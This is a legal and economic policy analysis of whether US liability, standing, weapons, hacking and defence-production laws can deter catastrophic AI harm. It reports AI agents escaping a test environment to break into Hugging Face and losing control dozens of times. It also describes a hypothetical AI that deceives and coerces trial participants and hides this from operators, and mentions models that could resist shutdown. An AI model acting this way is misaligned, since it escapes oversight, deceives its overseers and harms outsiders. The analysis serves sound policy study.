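The clearest loss may be in examinations that do not lead to lawsuits. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had found credit-card lenders whose scoring models gave Black and Hispanic applicants worse results, and had told the lenders to look for less discriminatory versions. By spring 2026 the agency had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in examinations or enforcement and instead looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Because examinations are confidential, the public cannot know how many lenders would otherwise have had to change their models.

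## Why enforcement after harm suits fraud and discrimination but not an unprecedented catastrophe

The EEOC and the CFPB work mainly by pursuing a particular employer or lender over an injury that has occurred or is likely, and would do so even if they had kept every document they withdrew in 2025. The FTC does much the same under Section 5. This harm-based enforcement can handle fraud and discrimination because those wrongs happen often and rarely cost more than the wrongdoer can pay. An AI catastrophe would be rare and would cost more than the wrongdoer could pay, though some legal scholars think courts could still deter one.

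### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when society should make people pay for the accidents they cause and when it should tell them in advance how to behave. The answer depends on four things:

1. Who knows more about the risk. A company that understands its own activity better than any official can choose better precautions, which favours liability.
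2. Whether the company could pay for the harm. It has little reason to fear a judgment for more than it owns.
3. Whether it might escape a lawsuit, because victims don't know who hurt them or have lost too little to sue.
4. What each system costs to run. Courts have work to do only when someone sues, while regulators must also check companies that never hurt anyone.

Shavell compared regulation with private lawsuits, but a public agency that acts after harm also needs a defendant it can find and make pay. The agency has the advantage that it can sue on behalf of thousands of people who each lost a few dollars.

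| | Consumer fraud | Hiring discrimination | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | The seller, who knows what its product can do | The employer, which can compare pass rates | Developers know most, but nobody knows the risk well |
| Can the injurer pay? | Usually, unless the money has gone | Usually | No |
| Might it escape suit? | Often, unless an agency steps in | Often, because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected | Quite possibly, if nobody can trace the cause or the courts stop working |
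| Administrative cost | Much lower than checking every advertisement in advance | Much lower than inspecting every employer | Advance checks would cover only a few developers |

Enforcement after harm is imperfect for fraud and discrimination, but an agency can uncover more claims and recover more money by demanding records and suing sooner. The sums are also small enough to collect, as with iTutorGroup's $365,000 settlement.

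The best argument for liability in the case of catastrophe comes from the table's first row. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that officials understand frontier models less well than the laboratories do. He writes that regulation can make companies adopt established safety practices, but that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to look for better methods. This is a good point about incentives, but it depends on the developer expecting to pay.

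Shavell concluded that society had mostly made sensible choices, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he showed that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

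### When the damage exceeds what a company can lose

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1% to 0.5%. Its expected benefit to society is:

(0.01 − 0.005) × $1 trillion = $5 billion

The precaution is worth five times its price. But if the developer can lose only $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected saving is:

(0.01 − 0.005) × $100 billion = $0.5 billion

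A developer that cares only about money will not spend $1 billion on a precaution that saves it half a billion. It would need at least $200 billion at stake before the precaution paid for itself. An essay in Noema likewise argues that if a system kills a million people, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets once the damages are enough to bankrupt it.

The figure of $100 billion is plausible for a large laboratory. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed for its stock market listing, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Shareholders also stand to lose the value of the business, which CBS News expected to exceed $1 trillion in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company with all of that at stake would buy the precaution in this example, but it would still spend too little on preventing anything worse. In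 *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Halving a 1% chance of that loss would be worth $80 billion to society, but no more than $5 billion to shareholders with $1 trillion to lose.

Companies also take precautions for reasons other than lawsuits, since a catastrophe would affect their employees too. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A company that acts alone may lose customers to less careful rivals, so it has reason to want the checks to apply to everyone.

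Stricter liability would make it easier for victims to win a judgment, but a bankrupt company still could not pay it. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes they cause, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Some legislators want to limit liability instead. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the protection would apply only if the developer published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

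### What 100 safe releases can prove

Hiring software makes thousands of similar decisions, and an investigator can use them to tell bias from luck. No such record exists for catastrophes. Suppose developers have released 100 frontier models and none has caused one. If every release carried the same risk *p*, and one release had no effect on another, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − *p*)^100. To find the highest risk that is still compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level, set that chance to 5%:

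(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.03

100 releases without a catastrophe cannot rule out a risk of about 3% per release. If a catastrophe caused a $1 trillion loss, a 3% risk would mean an expected cost of $30 billion per release. The real risk may be far lower, or practically zero, which would also fit the same record. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe.

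Regulators also couldn't tell from the record whether the $1 billion precaution worked. The chance of getting through 100 releases safely is 37% if the risk per release is 1%, and 61% if it is 0.5%. A clean record would therefore give a regulator very little evidence about which risk it faced.

The assumptions are also generous. Each new model can do things its predecessors could not, so the hundredth release is not a repeat of the first. Several developers may rely on the same flawed safeguard, so their releases may not be independent.

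People can have good grounds for predicting a harm that has never happened. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. In 2025 they treated the evidence on scams, bias and privacy violations as established, and the evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control as growing but unclear. They wrote that this puts policymakers in a dilemma, because acting early may lead to useless precautions and waiting may make it too late for any.

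### Suing over a risk

Private plaintiffs in federal court also need standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A job applicant rejected by a program has such an injury, but someone who fears that the next frontier model will help terrorists probably does not.

The Supreme Court took a strict view of future injuries in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would probably intercept their conversations with people abroad. Some had paid to travel and meet their contacts in person. The Court held, five to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs were relying on a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities". It also held that they could not create standing to sue by spending money to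 avoid such an uncertain harm. But the Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit agency that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, and those people could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not sue for damages over the false alerts, which had stayed in TransUnion's files. The Court held that a risk of future harm may justify an order to prevent it if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial, but that the risk alone does not justify damages. A single request from a lender could have released the misleading information in those files. Much more would have to happen for a model's release to lead to an epidemic, including a stranger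 plotting to cause one.

These cases limit private plaintiffs more than they limit regulators. A federal agency does not have to show that it was injured itself in order to enforce a statute. In *TransUnion*, one reason the Court gave for barring suits by unharmed plaintiffs was that the Constitution leaves general enforcement of the law to the executive branch. If Congress made it illegal to release a frontier model without certain tests, an agency could act on the first untested release. Its power would still depend on its statute. Under section 5(n), for example, the FTC would have to show that injury to consumers was at least likely.

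State courts may set their own rules on who can sue, so standing might not stop a case there. But tort law, which governs compensation for wrongs, usually still requires an actual injury.

### Making developers pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe, because they would be unable to pay afterward. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests the harm could have been far worse, the victims would receive punitive damages that reflect the larger danger.

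He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a drug and cannot find enough volunteers. It deceives and coerces people into taking part and conceals this from its operators. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 for their injuries.

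Not every injury says equally much about catastrophe. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* therefore gives a general formula for a plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm too large for anyone to pay, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for. EP measures how closely the catastrophic risk is tied to the plaintiff's injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average across all the injuries. In the clinical trial, each participant has 1% of the losses and the last fraction is 1, so the result is again $20 million.

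The $2 billion award makes the developer pay for the full risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the near miss had a one in ten chance of happening, the developer would have expected to pay only a tenth of that amount. Weil's formula corrects for this because CT is an expected amount, so it would fall from $10 million to $1 million and the total award would rise to $20 billion. But he also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which would remove the correction. If the risk were larger or the near miss less likely, the correct award could exceed what the company can pay, and the original problem would return.

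Juries would also have to estimate N. Weil proposes that experts test whether a model could carry out particular catastrophic plans and how likely it would be to try, then estimate the risk as it looked when the developer released the system, without hindsight. Yet he also argues that a jury is better placed than a regulator because the failure has revealed new information about the danger. That argument is hard to reconcile with his rule against hindsight, under which experts could use the failure to decide where to look but should not raise their estimate of the probability because of it.

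Existing law would obstruct such large punitive awards. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, as Weil acknowledges. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and in the clinical trial they are 200 times as high. The Court had upheld a ratio of 526 to 1 in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the defendant had intended much more harm than it caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe would be outside the case. Weil thinks state courts could reform their own rules and legislatures could act faster, but neither could overturn these constitutional limits.

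The proposal also depends on near misses. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that it would fail for dangers that give no warning. An engineered pathogen could be one, since the first successful attack might be the catastrophe. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he accepts another objection, that developers might suppress small failures without doing much about large ones. He would address this by weighting EP heavily, but EP is probably the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

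Punishment may also discourage disclosure. An AI developer that could face a $2 billion award after admitting to a near miss would have good reason to keep quiet. Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem by offering pilots some protection. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an inadvertent violation.

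### Compulsory insurance

Weil also proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would have to pay for the harm a developer caused, so it would inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more if they were poor. A developer that could not get affordable cover could not deploy its system. Insurance would therefore restrain developers before any harm occurred, and Weil calls it a hybrid of liability and regulation. It would need a law to impose it and someone to check that developers had complied.

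Insurers offer far too little cover for an AI catastrophe. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the same article, the head of an AI insurance firm says that cover worth billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". OpenAI had reportedly obtained about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Many general insurers are withdrawing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster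 could be too big*).

AI is particularly hard to insure because one failure in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. A broker quoted in AI Central's *The coverage gap* thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not that kind of correlated loss.

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose raising money through catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors in these bonds receive a high annual return but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Reti and Weil assume that five laboratories would each pay $10 million a year and that investors would want a return of 10% to 14%. These payments would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which they think could grow to a few billion dollars.

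Even $500 million of coverage would not change the decision about the $1 billion precaution. The precaution would save the insurer 0.5% of that amount, so the insurer could sensibly cut the premium by at most $2.5 million. The precaution would be worthwhile only if insurance added $100 billion to the $100 billion that the developer can already lose. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, since insurers can go bankrupt too. He expects insurance to help indirectly, because better containment and security against theft would reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. That seems plausible for loss of control, but it is less clear for weapons, where the dangerous model may be working as its developer intended.

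He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages if one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. That would provide more money for victims. But the careless company would still lose no more than it owns, so the arrangement would improve its behaviour only if rivals could inspect or pressure it.

### Stopping a release in court

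A court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before anyone is hurt. This avoids the problem of a defendant who can't pay for the harm, but the judge still needs enough evidence of the danger. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, rejecting a lower court's view that a possibility was enough. The 1% risk in the earlier example is far too high for a trillion-dollar loss, but few judges would call the loss likely.

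The FTC has an easier route because it can ask a federal court to halt a practice without proving irreparable harm. It needs only reason to believe that a company is breaking, or is about to break, a law it enforces. But it must also show the court that it would probably win the case, and no law it enforces forbids releasing a dangerous model as such. The agency would also need to learn of the danger in time, and a developer can train and use a model internally for months without announcing it.

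### Whether the 2026 incidents change the argument

After the Hugging Face breach and the other incidents of 2026, the claim that AI agents can act outside the limits their operators set is hard to dismiss as speculation. Regulators could also respond to such incidents much more easily than to a catastrophe, because each has an identifiable developer and at least one affected organisation, and an agency with the right statute could order changes to the safeguards that failed.

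The incidents provide less evidence about the chance of mass death. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires an agent to escape its limits (1%), then gain access to something lethal (10%), and then act before anyone stops it (10%). The combined chance is 1 in 10,000. If the incidents showed that the chance of the first step was really 50%, the total would rise fiftyfold, to 1 in 200. That increase would matter greatly to anyone deciding how much to spend on precautions, but it may make no difference in court, where the plaintiff would still be relying on a chain of possibilities. The breaches also provide almost no evidence about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

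Developers' admissions may matter more in future lawsuits. CBS News reports that Anthropic's filing to investors describes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that could resist being shut down. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders. But a developer that has described a danger in writing will find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen it, and a plaintiff trying to prove recklessness would probably quote the filing.

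### The cost of preventing a danger that is not there

Rules that apply before harm can be expensive mistakes. The $1 billion precaution is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a $1 trillion loss by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the true risk were 0.01% and the precaution halved it, the expected benefit would be $50 million and society would waste $950 million on every release. Regulators can't tell from the record of 100 safe releases whether the precaution is worthwhile, because that record is consistent with both a risk of 0.01% and one of 3%. A clean record after the rule took effect wouldn't show that the rule was needed either.

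*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments have a poor record of regulating technologies before they understand them. Its main example is nuclear power. Winter and Bullock think overregulation made it uncompetitive and probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution from other fuels. Congress regulated digital home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of the law obsolete. Winter and Bullock add that such laws are hard to change once institutions and companies have adapted to them. Delaying a capable AI system may also be dangerous if it could have prevented a pandemic or a war.

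This is a strong argument against an early ban or strict licensing, but a weaker one against all preventive law. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend heavily on expertise and information now, because building an institution takes years. Shavell (2012) observes in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that regulators usually check compliance whether or not harm occurs, which is costly when there are millions of people to check. But only a few companies train frontier models. Requiring them to test for known dangers and report near misses would cost far less than $1 billion per release, so relatively little money would be wasted if the regulator had overestimated the risk.

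## Weapons and computer-crime laws, and where they stop

Congress has outlawed developing or possessing biological and chemical weapons, so federal prosecutors can bring charges before anyone uses one. Other laws control access to dangerous pathogens and nuclear weapon designs. These laws come closer to a mandate over AI-enabled weapons than any consumer or privacy statute does. But Congress wrote them for people who handle weapons, pathogens or secrets, and a company that sells a general-purpose AI model usually handles none of these.

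| Law | Whom it covers | Which harm | Before or after harm | Information the government can get | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act | Anyone | Biological weapons | Before an attack, once someone starts work on a weapon | Whatever a warrant or subpoena can reach | Prison, seizure, a court injunction |
| Chemical weapons statute | Anyone, with extra rules for chemical plants | Chemical weapons | Before an attack, including during preparation | The same, plus declarations and inspections from plants | Prison, seizure, a court injunction |
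| Federal Select Agent Program | Laboratories and people that hold listed pathogens or toxins | Theft, release or misuse of them | Before a laboratory may hold them | Registrations, inventories, inspections | Loss of registration, fines |
| Atomic Energy Act | Anyone with restricted data | Disclosure of nuclear weapon information | Before disclosure | Permit applications and security records | Refusal of access, a court injunction, prison |

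### Knowingly helping to make a weapon

The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act implements a treaty that bans biological weapons. Its main provision, section 175 of title 18, punishes anyone who "knowingly" develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) allows a life sentence and also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies. Possessing agents without a peaceful purpose is a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of 10 years according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

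If someone uses a chatbot to plan a toxin attack and starts gathering materials, prosecutors may be able to charge him with an attempt. Charging the chatbot's developer would be much harder. An AI model is not a pathogen, a toxin, or equipment designed to spread one, so prosecutors would have to rely on a clause covering anyone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization". The federal criminal code defines an organization as a person other than an individual, so this clause would not cover help for a lone attacker. The general law on aiding a crime could cover it, but only if the developer meant to help the crime succeed.

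Knowledge is the larger obstacle. A developer may suspect that a few of its millions of users want to build a weapon but not know which ones. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies for knowingly helping the group. The companies knew that the group used their platforms, but the Court unanimously held that offering it the same service as everyone else did not make them liable without a closer connection to the attack. That was a civil case under a different law, but a developer facing charges under section 175 would surely cite it. The developer would have a much weaker defense if its staff had recognized a particular group's weapons project and kept the account open.

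Section 177 lets the government ask a court to stop conduct that section 175 prohibits. In theory, the government could use this power to block a model's release. The Institute for Law & AI found no precedent for such a suit against a technology with legitimate uses. The U.S. Congress also said in the act that it did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research.

The chemical weapons statute, which dates from 1998, is broader. It prohibits helping "any person" to obtain a chemical weapon, so helping a lone attacker counts, and the government can seek an injunction against mere preparation. But the helper must act knowingly, and the Supreme Court has read the statute more narrowly than its words suggest. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's car, mailbox and doorknob, because Congress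 had not clearly meant to cover an ordinary local assault. The Commerce Department also licenses the production and import of restricted chemicals under the chemical weapons treaty but, as the Institute points out, it does not license tools that could help someone make them.

Congress came closer to regulating instructions in 1999, when it made teaching someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction a crime. The law applies only if the teacher intends the instructions to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the particular learner intends to use them that way. A developer that answers the same question for anyone who asks would usually meet neither condition.

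### Physical pathogens and nuclear secrets

The Federal Select Agent Program, which Congress strengthened after the 2001 anthrax attacks, works more like the FDA's control of new drugs. A laboratory must register before it may hold Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria or dozens of other listed agents. The FBI checks the people who will have access to them, and inspectors can visit. The program also covers some genetic material that could produce a listed virus. But a laboratory does not have to register to store a virus's genetic sequence on a computer or run a model trained on it.

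The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could try to extend the program to AI models. The statute requires it to set security measures that "prevent access" to listed agents for terrorism or other crimes, and an AI model might help someone gain that access by making the agent. The Institute thought HHS might be able to oversee specialized models for drug discovery or gene editing, but not frontier models generally. It also found that HHS interprets its own power too narrowly to attempt this, and it expected courts to reject a licensing system based on this provision alone.

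The Atomic Energy Act is different because it controls information. It treats data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as "Restricted Data", even if someone outside government produced it. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, even though the article drew largely on public sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar material.

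A language model that inferred a weapon design from physics papers would raise the same problem. The Institute suggests that the Energy Department could declare that models that fail certain safety tests are likely to produce restricted data, and require permits for them. But one of the act's main prohibitions applies only when someone has "reason to believe" that the data will be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation, which may be hard to show about a developer before release. A court might also find that the permit system unconstitutionally restrained speech. The Institute considers such licensing somewhat unlikely without new legislation. Congress has passed no equivalent law for information about pathogens, and scientists publish most of that information openly.

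### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who has instructions for building a virus may still need to buy DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening could stop an attacker from acting on an AI model's advice, though it doesn't change the model itself.

US policy on screening relies mainly on conditions attached to research money. In Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the White House science office to write a screening framework, which it released in April 2024. The framework required recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that followed it. A supplier whose customers were all privately funded did not have to follow it.

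In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed that August without a new version. The order also called for a strategy to extend screening to research without federal funding, and for a legislative proposal if officials lacked the authority.

The Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023 would have required HHS to write rules making screening compulsory for suppliers, but Congress did not pass it. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department write the rules instead. Without such a law, a supplier that declines to screen loses only the customers who have federal grants.

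### Hacking without a human hacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The obvious law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. It applies to anyone, and prosecutors can use it before a break-in does serious damage. But its main offences require intent. One example in Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it.

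OpenAI's staff intended to test how well the agents could hack, but no public evidence suggests they intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. If an employee had carried out the attack, the company would have been liable, as Weil observes in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* The law does not treat an AI agent as an employee. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled that year that an AI agent cannot itself violate the hacking law, although the person behind it might.

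The Mondaq commentary tries to get around this problem with a CFAA offence that includes recklessness, which might cover a company that disables a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to an outside network. But recklessness in this offence applies only to the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Prosecutors would therefore have to persuade a court that OpenAI intended the access because it took the risk of letting its agents loose, which would be a considerable stretch. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by The Straits Times, also doubted that a criminal case would succeed.

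Victims can sue under the CFAA, but they too must prove a violation, and the act excludes claims for negligently designed software. An ordinary negligence suit looks more promising, because the victim would only need to show that the company had been careless and that harm was foreseeable. Calo expected OpenAI to argue that nothing like this had happened before, a defence that later companies will not have. Hugging Face's chief executive said on July 31 that the company would not take legal action at that time.

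Britain would face much the same difficulty. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, prosecutors must show that someone intended to gain access to a computer and knew that the access was unauthorized.

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that Congress may have to rewrite the CFAA's rules on intent, because the law assumes that a human meant to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found experts divided over whether to use the CFAA, the FTC's powers or a new law. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to companies that operate AI agents. The report of the bill needs confirmation from a stronger source.

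### The investigations into OpenAI

Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that the FBI learned of the break-in before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes. That would exclude OpenAI unless investigators found evidence that it had created its models for that purpose. Mills reported in mid-October that no one had filed criminal charges.

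State attorneys general moved faster by using consumer law. In early August, 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). They suggested in their letter that the company might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy (City & State PA, 2026). They also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that it had the tests under control. A letter cannot compel a company to stop, but Alabama followed it with a formal investigation under its consumer protection law (Reuters, *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face*, 2026) and sent a subpoena (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

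The FTC included security incidents in its wider investigation of AI companies. Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened his own inquiry on September 9 and gave OpenAI until October 1 to produce documents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The subcommittee can expose what a company did, but it cannot fine OpenAI or order it to change its tests.

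California went furthest. On November 16 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

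Bonta relies on two broad laws, neither of which requires him to prove that OpenAI intended a break-in. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and it lets a court order the defendant to remove the danger. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that California wants the court to require monitoring and secure testing. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

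The state is asking for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge found that the two named OpenAI entities each committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The count could be much higher if the judge based it on misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated from its misleading communications about pelvic mesh. For OpenAI, the orders on testing would probably matter more than the money.

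The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to the sale of opioids. OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court had ruled on the allegations when California announced the case.

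If Bonta wins, a general state law will have given a court power over loss of control without a new mandate from the legislature. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and his evidence came from actual incidents. He would have had a much weaker case against a developer whose agents had never escaped.

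### Punishing misuse and requiring safety

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to help him grow a pathogen, and the police arrest him before he can release it. Section 175 has worked as Congress intended, and he may spend the rest of his life in prison. But the law does not require the developer to find out why its safeguards failed or to test its next model for the same weakness. A court could impose conditions such as outside monitoring if the developer were convicted of a crime, but prosecutors would have to prove that it knew what the man was doing.

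Some lawyers and officials see less need for new duties. Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, a law firm's advice to businesses, warns that companies may already face criminal and civil liability when their agents exceed their limits. Patel objected to punishing people who lawfully create something that a criminal then alters. Contracts can also provide some protection. Developers' terms of use generally forbid weapons work and hacking, and a developer can close a suspicious account without proving a crime. Its business customers can insist on security audits or compensation terms before they buy.

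This argument is fairly persuasive for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim could identify the developer and the developer could probably pay for the damage. It is weaker for weapons. Someone prepared to kill thousands of people already risks life imprisonment, so harsher sentences would add little deterrence. The people an engineered disease might kill have no contract with the developer and no say in how carefully it checks its users. And if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it can't stop someone from using the model by closing their account.

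## Defense production, emergency and export-control powers

Prosecutors need a suspect before they can use the weapons and hacking laws, but the president can use broad powers over defence industries, foreign transactions and exports even if nobody has committed a crime. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand safety-test results from AI developers. In June 2026 President Trump's Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company took both offline within hours.

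| | Defense Production Act, section 705 | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Any person or company with relevant information | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals with a foreign country or national | Anyone who sends controlled items abroad or releases controlled technology to a foreign national |
| Which harm | Threats to national defence, broadly defined | An emergency that comes largely from abroad | Foreign military use, weapons proliferation and other threats to national security |
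| Before or after harm | Before | Before, once the president has declared an emergency | Before |
| Information the government can get | Reports, records and testimony | Records of foreign transactions | Licence applications and export records |
| What it can order | Answers only | A ban or conditions on a transaction | No export without a licence, which Commerce can refuse |

### Safety-test reports under the Defense Production Act

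Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to carry out the Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power, mostly to survey industries that supply the military. It last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A company that wilfully refuses to answer commits a crime, but the maximum fine is $10,000.

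Executive Order 14110 required companies that were training powerful models, or planned to, to report how they protected the training process, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do harm. The order's definition of such models included those that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon or could evade human control through deception. This probably came closer to covering AI catastrophe than any other federal reporting requirement has.

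Until Commerce settled on a better definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A data centre with 25,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, manages 10^19 operations a second in total. It would reach the threshold in:

10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The same data centre would pass that in under three hours.

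Commerce announced in January 2024 that it had begun to demand the reports, and in September it proposed a rule that would have made companies file them quarterly. It had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could demand the same reports without a new law if Congress has kept the section in force.

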